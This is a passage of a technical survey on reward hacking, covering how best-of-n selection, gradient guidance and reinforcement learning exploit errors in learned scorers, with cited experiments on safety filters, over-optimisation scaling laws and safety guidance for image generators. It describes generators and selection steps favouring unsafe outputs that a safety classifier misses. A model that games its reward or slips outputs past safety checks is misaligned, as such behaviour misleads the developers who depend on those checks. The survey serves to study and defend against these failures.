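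The protection is weak on prompts where the base model rarely produces answers with the minimum energy. Suppose 99.8% of the answers to a dangerous request are harmful and detected by the scorer, 0.1% are refusals, and 0.1% are harmful answers that the scorer mistakes for safe. The refusals and the undetected harmful answers both have energy 0, the minimum. Strong steering removes the detected harmful answers, leaving an even split between refusals and harmful answers.

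In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what reward a developer should use if it has to stay between 0 and a cap B. They prove that the KL from the base model is then at most of order λB. They also prove that, if the developer can rank answers correctly, the best reward under the cap gives B to answers above a prompt-dependent threshold and 0 to answers below it. With an inaccurate scorer, this two-level reward still gives some bad answers the full B, but none can gain more than a good answer does.

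### Best-of-n and the winner's curse

Best-of-n, which keeps the best-scoring of n outputs from the base model, needs no gradients and no access to the model's probabilities. To describe its effect, let u be the share of the base model's outputs that a given output outscores. If no two outputs tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model, and the selected output has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

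KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The density is never more than n, so best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely. Best-of-n also ignores the size of the scores. In the example, an energy of −5 has the same effect as an energy of −0.1, because either one beats every acceptable output. The table assumes that tiny differences in score break ties between outputs of the same kind.

| n | KL (nats) | Harmful outputs |
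|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 22.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% |

Three draws are enough to remove nearly all the detected harm, and mistaken outputs are still rare at that point. Composition with the same faulty energy never gets below 2.3%. More draws are more likely to include a mistaken output, and whenever one is present, the sampler selects it.

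Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. But overestimation alone doesn't make the selected output less safe. Suppose each score is the output's true safety plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. On average, half of the top-scoring output's lead over a typical output is then error and half is real, so its true safety keeps rising with n. True safety falls only if the highest scores come mainly from errors on bad outputs, as they do in the example.

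### When more selection makes outputs worse

Khalaf and colleagues prove that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for steady improvement as well as an eventual decline. Under their conditions, quality can decline at large n only if it falls as the score rises among the highest-scoring outputs. The scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence about whether a large n is safe.

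The theorem is also too general as stated, both for best-of-n and for the composed distribution. For example, if an output of rank u has quality 1 + cos(log(−log u)), which lies between 0 and 2, mean quality under best-of-n falls until n is about 17, rises until n is about 396, and then falls again. The proof applies a result about the sign changes of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion still holds for best-of-n if quality has a single peak as the score rank increases.

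HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues built on this theorem, looks for the turning point. The developer first obtains trusted quality judgements r for a sample of outputs and converts their scores to ranks. HedgeTune then finds the n at which the derivative of mean quality is zero:

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). It holds n fixed and adjusts λ until the score and true quality no longer vary together, much like the covariance condition for the composed distribution. The derivative of expected true quality with respect to λ is zero at that point, but this can mark a minimum as well as a maximum, so the developer should check quality on both sides.

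In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score equal to true quality except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

They also trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, AlpacaRM, whose scores stood in for true quality. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where quality rose and then fell, tuning n or λ found the peak. In runs where the score conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which is the base model. Tuning can therefore limit the damage from a bad scorer but can't supply useful information that the scorer lacks.

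All of this depends on judgements from a source the developer trusts more than the scorer. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related check that measures how true quality varies with score rank on an audited set of outputs. The developer can use the result to decide whether to allow more draws.

### Ranking the outputs that pass a safety filter

Many systems use a learned safety filter and then choose the most helpful output that passes. This ranking can exploit the filter's errors even though it doesn't use the safety score, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Suppose a small share ε of the generator's outputs are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model ranks them above every safe output. About 3/ε draws then give a 95% chance of returning an unsafe output. This can happen even when the average errors of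 both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

In a test on language models, Wachi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. They used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark as an independent judge.

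With one response per prompt, the judge rated 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter as unsafe. Choosing the best of 256 with the Beaver reward model raised this to 13.4%, while choosing with Skywork, from the same responses and with the same filter, lowered it to 6.8%. So the filter's errors became more or less common among the chosen responses depending on how the reward model ranked them. All the responses that passed the filter were unsafe in only 1.6% of cases. In the other failures, the reward model ranked an unsafe response above a safe one that had also passed.

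They also tested a method that limits how far selection can concentrate on a few responses. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level. With Skywork, the unsafe share was 8.7%, worse than with ordinary best-of-256, because the method also reduced the effect of a ranking that was helping. The method can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has accepted.

Selection has similar problems in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot controllers that turn camera images and instructions into actions. Learned safety and task scores are used to choose among candidate actions, and as the number of candidates grows, the chosen action is more likely to have an over-optimistic score. Soft best-of-n with 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single selection strength was best for both task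 success and safety under every type of scorer error.

### Errors that only a gradient can find

Best-of-n can exploit only the scorer's errors that appear in the base model's own samples, but a gradient can lead the sampler to errors that random sampling would almost never reach. The result can be an adversarial example, which often looks unchanged to a person but gets a completely different answer from the classifier.

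Images are so vulnerable because tiny changes to many values can add up to a large change in energy. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1 raises or lowers the scorer's energy by 0.001. Shifting every value by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the energy by about 0.004. Using the gradient to choose the direction of each shift lowers the energy by about 2, which no practical number of random draws would achieve. On a scale from −1 to 1 these shifts are barely visible, but at λ = 1 they make the image's safety factor about seven times as large.

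Ordinary classifier training does little to prevent a sampler from exploiting the classifier. It rewards correct answers on the training images but, as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) points out, places no direct requirement on the gradients. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore steer a sampler in very different directions.

Noise makes the problem worse, because the sampler uses the scorer's gradients while the image is still noisy. *GradCheck* (2024) trained two otherwise identical classifiers, one on clean images and one on images at every noise level. The classifier trained on clean images was 99.2% accurate on clean images but only 26.65% accurate on noisy ones. The one trained on noise reached 64.1% on noisy images and stayed above 99% on clean ones. The 64.1% is a good result, since about a third of the noisy images had no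 visible structure.

Developers who have only a scorer for finished outputs usually apply it to the denoised estimate. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that this kind of guidance is more sensitive to adversarial gradients than guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images. The base model's denoising steps make the image more realistic and may remove some adversarial patterns, but they have less influence as λ increases. Guidance that is too strong can also produce bad images with excellent scores, even if the scorer is correct.

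### Scorers that wrongly report safety

A scorer can also fail by making the safety method inactive. Besides exact formulas, Gadginmath and colleagues tried barriers made from neural network classifiers and from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. These barriers failed several times because the classifier labeled an unsafe image as safe with high confidence. The barrier condition was already satisfied, so the sampler made no correction.

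The mathematical guarantee still held in these cases, but it guaranteed only that the classifier would label the image safe. The paper describes the tests as preliminary and gives no failure rate. A barrier has one advantage over an energy without a floor, because it stops pushing once its condition holds and so doesn't favor images that look even safer. But when it acts, it makes the smallest change that satisfies the classifier, which is close to how adversarial examples are usually made.

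Overconfidence has a similar effect on ordinary guidance. When a classifier is almost certain of the desired label, the gradient of its log probability is close to zero and guidance nearly stops. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) found that for the most confident quarter of samples, an ImageNet classifier was nearly certain through most of sampling, even while the image was only partly formed.

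One of their remedies gives less weight to the samples in a batch on which the classifier is most confident. This improved FID only from 5.34 to 5.28, while precision fell by 0.01 and recall rose by 0.01. Adding a term that keeps the classifier's predictions closer to a smoother target lowered FID to 5.12. Fine-tuning a classifier so that its confidence better matched its accuracy improved a different baseline from 6.15 to 5.94, but recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66. These gains are small and concern image classes, and FID would barely change if a safety classifier missed something harmful.

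### Keeping the image close to the base model

Some methods leave the sampling steps alone and adjust the starting noise instead. They generate an image, compute the gradient of its score with respect to the noise, change the noise slightly and repeat. The generator stays frozen, but the search can reach images that the generator would almost never produce from random noise. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from DNO, an earlier method of this kind. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced an almost black picture without the white cat the prompt asked for. When the reward was an aesthetic score, its image for the prompt "a fly" was highly rated but contained no fly.

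DNO already keeps the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. MIRA therefore adds a penalty that depends on the generation process itself:

β·Σ σ_t²·(‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖²)

Here z₀ is the original noise, z is the adjusted noise, s is the generator's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The paper presents this as an upper bound on the KL between the two image distributions. But it compares only the sizes of the scores, not their directions, so it can be close to zero for two quite different images. It can also be negative, which a true upper bound on KL cannot be.

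CMMD, a separate measure of the distance between sets of images, gives better evidence that MIRA's images stay close to the base model's. The distance from 900 base-model images was 0.281 for DNO's images and 0.063 for MIRA's. As expected, MIRA's images had lower rewards than DNO's.

In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated these images from simple animal prompts, and both methods optimized the aesthetic reward. The advantage was much smaller with newer generators and more varied prompts. People preferred MIRA to DNO in 55.75% of comparisons with SDXL, and to ReNO, another noise-adjusting method, in 63.35% with SDXL-Turbo. None of these rewards measured safety.

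### Robust classifiers, ensembles and selection without gradients

A robust classifier is trained to resist small adversarial changes. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* found that its gradients add less adversarial noise to an image and produce changes that look more like the intended class. Javid and colleagues describe the resulting improvement in image generation as minor. Robust training also requires a new classifier, so *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) instead looks for ways to use classifiers trained only on clean images. Even a perfectly smooth scorer can be wrong about an entire kind of harm, as in the three-outcome example, and robustness to small changes would not correct that error.

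An ensemble combines several scorers, for instance by using the highest energy that any of them gives. This works well if the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose a second scorer in the three-outcome example catches half of the mistaken outputs and agrees with the original scorer about everything else. Harm at λ = 1 falls from 13.7% to 7.5%, but at λ = 2 it is still 92%, because stronger steering shifts more of the samples onto the errors that both scorers share. Similarly, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier research in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Using the highest energy also lets one scorer's false alarm suppress a harmless output.

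Selection without gradients avoids adversarial patterns that the base model would not produce by itself. Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with best-of-50 on 45 animal prompts at equal running time, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the aesthetic reward, GPT-4o preferred MIRA on 24 prompts and best-of-50 on 21, so neither was clearly better. It preferred a particle method called DAS to MIRA on 28 of the 45. MIRA did much better when the reward was darkness, winning 80% of the comparisons with best-of-50, probably because the base model rarely produces very dark images.

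Selection is a reasonable default for a learned safety score if the base model often produces safe outputs. A few draws will then usually include a safe one, and so few draws also limit how much the scorer's mistakes can affect the result. If safe outputs are rare, the developer needs many draws, and each one is another chance to include an unsafe output that the scorer rates as safe.

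## Does the generator learn to exploit the scorer when it is trained against it?

A developer can also build the safety energy into the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs, the scorer grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make well-graded outputs more likely. The trained generator needs no scorer at sampling time. But because training changes its weights, the generator can learn to produce anything the scorer grades well, including outputs the scorer grades well by mistake.

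### The same target as exact sampling

If training only maximises the mean reward, r = −E, the best generator always produces the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It can happen without any flaw in the scorer, because even a perfect scorer has a highest-scoring output, and users rarely want only that one.

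Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, KL(q‖p)/λ, for moving away from the base model. The composed distribution is the optimal solution to the resulting trade-off between energy and KL. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for agents, where x is a whole sequence of states. A perfectly trained generator would therefore favour the same scorer errors as a perfect sampler. In the earlier example with three kinds of output, where the scorer mistakenly rates 0.1% of outputs as unusually safe, both would give 13.7% harmful outputs at λ = 1.

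In practice, training falls short of this optimum by KL(q‖q_λ)/λ, where q is the trained generator's distribution and q_λ is the composed one. Korbak and colleagues use this gap to distinguish a wrong target from a poorly approximated one.

### What training changes

Training can reach outputs the base model almost never produces. Best-of-n chooses among the base model's outputs, so its KL divergence from the base model grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the generator the previous step produced.

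Training's ability to reach rare outputs can greatly improve capability. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for images in which text-recognition software could read the requested words. The score rose from 0.0002 to 0.5876 in 300 rounds of training. If the score were a success rate, best-of-n sampling from the original model would need about 4,400 draws per image to match the trained model. The starting score was so low partly because they had switched off classifier-free guidance. In the same way, training can reach rare outputs that fool a scorer.

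A shortcut learned in training also carries over to new prompts, because the generator uses the same weights for all of them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested trained image generators on two separate benchmarks. Even for the prompt "a photo of a cow", models trained on a human-preference score tended to produce unnatural colours, and models trained on object checks often produced duplicated or distorted objects.

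Finally, the generator may end up covering only a narrow part of the target distribution, because the objective penalises lost variety only weakly when λ is high. Suppose the composed distribution contains two equally likely kinds of output and the generator has learned only one. KL(q‖q_λ) is then log 2, and at λ = 10 the generator loses only 0.07 units of reward. If it has learned only one of 100 equally likely kinds, it loses 0.46. A generator that has stopped producing some kind of output also stops receiving rewards for it, so it is unlikely to relearn it.

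Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, compared how much seven training methods reduce the diversity of a model's images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0. They then measured diversity, as the perceptual distance between images, and ImageReward score, which they had not used for training.

| Training method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
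|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.51 | 0.916 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 0.643 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 0.829 | 0.640 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 0.965 | 0.647 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 0.723 | 0.548 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 0.653 |

TDPO lost a fifth of the base model's diversity, while B2Diff and SGPO lost none at almost the same training score. SGPO, Yan and colleagues' own method, applies the aesthetic reward only in the middle of denoising, and in the last steps it rewards images for staying close to the base model's. The methods also differ in their penalties, so they don't all have the same target, but the table shows that the same rise in training score doesn't always reduce diversity by the same amount.

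### Reward hacking in text-to-image training

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model with versions of 1 and 7 billion parameters, against four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts which images people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects in the prompt
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

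Training on each reward mostly improved that reward's score and closely related ones. Training the smaller model on HPS gave brighter, over-saturated images that matched the prompt less well, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM gave simple scenes built around the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO made the improvement steadier, but the images were still over-saturated.

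Under all four rewards, the models also produced physically impossible things, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one faulty and one sound, and checked which image each scorer scored higher. With ties counted as half correct, HPS was correct on 53% of the pairs, ORM on 56% and Grounding DINO on 58%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs.

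If a scorer gives images with and without faults the same energy on average, exact composition leaves the proportion of each roughly unchanged. So faults that persist through training are not by themselves evidence of exploitation. Exploitation would have to make images worse than the base model's, and the evidence for that is mixed. The table shows the larger model's results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. ArtifactReward is the remedy Hong and colleagues propose.

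| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
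| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS training fits the usual description of reward hacking, since the aesthetics grade rose while the realism and consistency grades fell below the base model's. But ORM training improved all three. In the smaller model, even HPS training improved all three, with realism rising from 0.355 to 0.452.

ArtifactReward is a vision-language model prompted to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "no". Hong and colleagues used an automatic search to find the wording of the question that best separated faulty from sound images in a set of about 200 generated images, without retraining the model. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs.

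Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. When combined with HPS, it reversed most of the gain in aesthetics over the base model. Some of that loss is probably intended, since the extra aesthetic score came partly from exaggerated colour.

### Training on a flattened reward

Some methods for training diffusion models compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the image and pass it back through the denoising steps to the weights, so training can directly follow the same adversarial directions as guidance. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, suspected that training exploits places where the reward is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image can lower it a lot. In one training run on HPS, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two preference models that they had not trained on. But sharpness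 and the scores both changed during training, so the correlations don't establish that sharpness caused the scores to fall.

Their method replaces the reward r(x) with its lowest value among images within a small distance ρ, which they approximate as

r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

An image then earns a high reward only if slightly different images would too. Kim and Sim also shift the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before computing each update. This needs a second pass through the generator but no new scorer.

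The table shows two of their comparisons. AlignProp and DRTune are existing training methods, and all the training used HPS.

| Model and training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, untrained | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
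| DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| DRTune, flattened reward | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary AlignProp raised HPS but lowered PickScore, while training with the flattened reward raised both. The flattened reward also raised HPS far more than ordinary training did, so the benefit probably comes partly from better optimisation, not only from less exploitation. On Stable Diffusion 3 the gains were small, and PickScore only returned to its starting level.

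Flattening does not reliably keep a generator close to its base model. It lowered the FID between the trained and untrained models' images from 76 to 49 when the training method was ReFL, but raised it from 89 to 93 when the method was DRTune. The evaluation also relies mainly on other learned preference models, which may share HPS's errors. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 people, but consider it too small for firm conclusions. Like Hong and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, they did not train against safety classifiers, so the evidence on whether image generators exploit safety scorers is indirect.

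### Over-optimisation curves in language models

Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure how true quality changes as a language model trains against an imperfect scorer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the small reward models and scored the outputs with the large one, calling the result the gold score.

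The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. The derivatives are zero at the peaks, which are at d = α/(2β) and d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

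Larger reward models and more training data both gave higher peaks, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A generator with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. So a larger generator did not exploit the scorer more in this range.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize against a scorer. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at the same score from the small reward model, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

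The same decline occurs in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These methods have no separate reward model, but the trained model can still exploit errors in what it learned from the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula.

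More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimise, given the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

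where p is the share of all answers that are suitable for a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 nats more KL. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit on the gain by 37%.

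They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each number of comparisons M, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest scorer, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peaks for this scorer therefore grew slowly with M, but the top two fits are too close to establish the exact form of the growth.

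The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the law is still untested for reinforcement learning. The proof also doesn't explain why quality eventually falls. It gives an upper limit on the gain, and the scorer it uses to approach that limit is the best possible estimate from the data, so optimising harder against it never lowers true quality on average.

### Heavy-tailed errors

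A KL penalty is meant to limit how much a generator can gain from the scorer's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality V plus an error X. It proves that the penalty cannot limit that gain if X has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

For example, suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The base model then produces an output with an error above one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. If another generator produces such outputs 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, its KL from the base model is 0.034 nats, but its mean reward is about 1,500 higher. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, the same KL could raise the mean error by at most 0.26.

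With such a tail, Z is infinite at any strength above zero, so the composed distribution does not exist. Real language models limit output length, so Z is finite, but a few extreme errors could still dominate it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scorer's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they give an example where it fails. True quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer makes large errors only on outputs with quality between −1 and 1. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, raising the reward threshold for keeping an output selects mostly from this middle range. They say the mean quality of the kept outputs approaches 0, but it actually approaches 1, because the threshold still favours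 the best outputs within the range. With either value, true quality does not rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found distributions consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. A generator that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 units of reward. A more powerful search or a different reward model could give a different result.

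Even with a heavy tail, training may not find these solutions. Kwa and colleagues expect both the reward and the KL to keep growing under an ordinary penalty, and true quality could still rise as a result. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a fixed value, because a generator can then increase its reward by making rare errors more extreme. They report that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying the penalty to the states a system visits instead of its actions, but they reply that KL has the same weakness there.

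An energy with a floor, such as a classifier's −log c, avoids the problem. Unbounded reward models are more exposed to it, and capping their scores also removes real differences in quality above the cap. Serious harm is possible even without a heavy tail. Gao and colleagues saw quality decline, and Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors and true quality were not independent.

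### What the remedies cost

KL penalties mainly determine how far training goes. Gao and colleagues found that runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. In image generators, Liang and colleagues found that a penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without one showed similar hacking at similar rewards. A penalty also prevents any true improvement that further training would have brought, and this loss can be large if training stops well before the true score peaks.

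Using several scorers limits shortcuts that only some of them reward. Liang and colleagues found that models trained only on GenEval, which checks for the requested objects and their properties, often left out the background. Adding HPS, a human preference score, restored richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but the hacking could still return with long training.

| Model | Reward | Base model | Trained alone | Trained with all three |
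|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | 0.156 | 0.639 | 0.499 |
| | HPS | 0.173 | 0.391 | 0.344 |
| | CLIP | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| | HPS | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| | CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |

Joint training kept between 55% and 93% of the gain from training on each reward alone. Every run lasted 300 rounds, so longer training might close some of the gap. Like ensembles at sampling time, joint training does not remove errors that all the scorers share, such as the warped objects in Hong and colleagues' images.

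Refreshing a scorer means finding the outputs on which it fails and correcting it. Hong and colleagues did something similar, but only once, when they built ArtifactReward from faulty images that models had generated. A single refresh may not be enough. In the three-outcome example, giving the mistaken outputs the same energy as other harmful ones reduces harm at λ = 1 from 13.7% to 0.3%. But if the corrected scorer still gives an energy of −5 to another 0.01% of outputs that are harmful, harm is 1.8% at λ = 1 and 70% at λ = 2. Each refresh also needs new labels, and every harmless output that the new scorer penalises reduces capability further.

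The last remedy is to keep the safety scorer out of training. None of these studies tested this with a safety scorer, but Yan and colleagues and Kim and Sim detected losses by using preference models they had not used in training. The drawback is that the generator learns nothing from the scorer. If the developer uses the scorer only to select outputs, the drawbacks and limits of best-of-n apply.

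Using one scorer for both training and sampling doesn't provide a second check. If training at strength λ₁ reaches its optimum and the developer then samples with the same energy at strength λ₂, the result is the composed distribution at strength λ₁ + λ₂, which favours the same errors more strongly. A scorer kept out of training can also lose some of its independence if the developer uses it to choose among saved versions of the model. Picking the best of 100 versions by its score has the same winner's curse as best-of-100 sampling.

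## How strong should the safety term be, and how can one tell what it cost?

Every method of applying a safety energy requires choosing its strength. Image generators offer the best evidence for comparing choices, because researchers have tested several safety terms on the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with many of the same prompts. The published results show large differences in safety, but they rarely show what caused a loss of quality.

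### Five safety terms for image generators

Schramowski and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) in 2023. It is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. At each step the network makes an extra prediction for a fixed list of unsafe phrases, and the sampler moves away from it:

guided prediction = usual guided prediction − μ·(prediction for unsafe phrases − prediction without a prompt)

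The difference in brackets acts as the gradient of log p(unsafe phrases | x), so this log probability is the safety energy and μ is its strength. SLD adjusts μ during sampling according to how far the prediction for the user's prompt is from the prediction for the unsafe phrases.

A list of phrases can miss unsafe content that nobody thought to name, so Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, steer away from example images instead. Their Safe Denoiser uses the same formula for images that the Safety-Aware Denoiser uses for text. It moves the denoised estimate away from the average of the unsafe images that x_t could become. The weight on this shift equals the odds that x_t will become one of them. In a two-dimensional test, half the correct weight left some samples in the unsafe region, and double the correct weight emptied both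 that region and the safe area around it.

Nobody can compute the unsafe estimate or the odds exactly for real images, so Kim and colleagues replace the estimate with a weighted average of 515 unsafe images, and the odds with a tuned constant times the sample's average closeness to those images. They apply the term only in the first 22% of the noise schedule, and only if the closeness passes a threshold.

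Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, use the same 515 images but write the energy out explicitly:

E(x) = (2/N)·Σ exp(−‖x − y_i‖²/(2σ²))

where y_i are the N unsafe images and σ sets how far their influence reaches. The energy is close to 0 for any image far from all of them, so it has the kind of floor that limits scorer exploitation. In the main safety test the term acts during the first 40% of the schedule.

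Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG), described in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025), changes the numerical encoding of the prompt instead of the image. It computes the energy of the denoised estimate and shifts the encoding in the direction that lowers it. For nudity, the energy is the total confidence of NudeNet, a nudity detector. For violence, it is the image's CLIP similarity to a short list of violent words. STG acts only in the middle part of sampling, while the energy exceeds a threshold. Changing the encoding can move the image only in directions that the generator associates with text, so STG does not target the composed distribution for that energy.

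Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, need no example images. Their scorer is either CLIP, which compares the image with 17 nudity-related words and 100 everyday categories, or a vision-language model that answers whether the image contains nudity. They define the energy as log p, where p is the probability that the image is unsafe. That energy has no floor, but their algorithm behaves differently. It multiplies the gradient of the log odds by 10p, and

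p·∇log(p/(1 − p)) = −∇log(1 − p)

so the sampler really follows the ordinary classifier energy, −log(1 − p), with a coefficient of 10. It does so at any step where p exceeds 0.5 and does nothing otherwise, which supplies the missing floor.

### Unsafe images and quality on harmless prompts

The main tests use prompts that attackers designed to make image generators produce nudity: 79 from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiff and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion. NudeNet checks the resulting images for nudity. To measure quality, the researchers generate images from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and report FID and a CLIP score for how well each image matches its caption. SAFREE, which appears in several rows, is an earlier method that edits unsafe words in the prompt's encoding.

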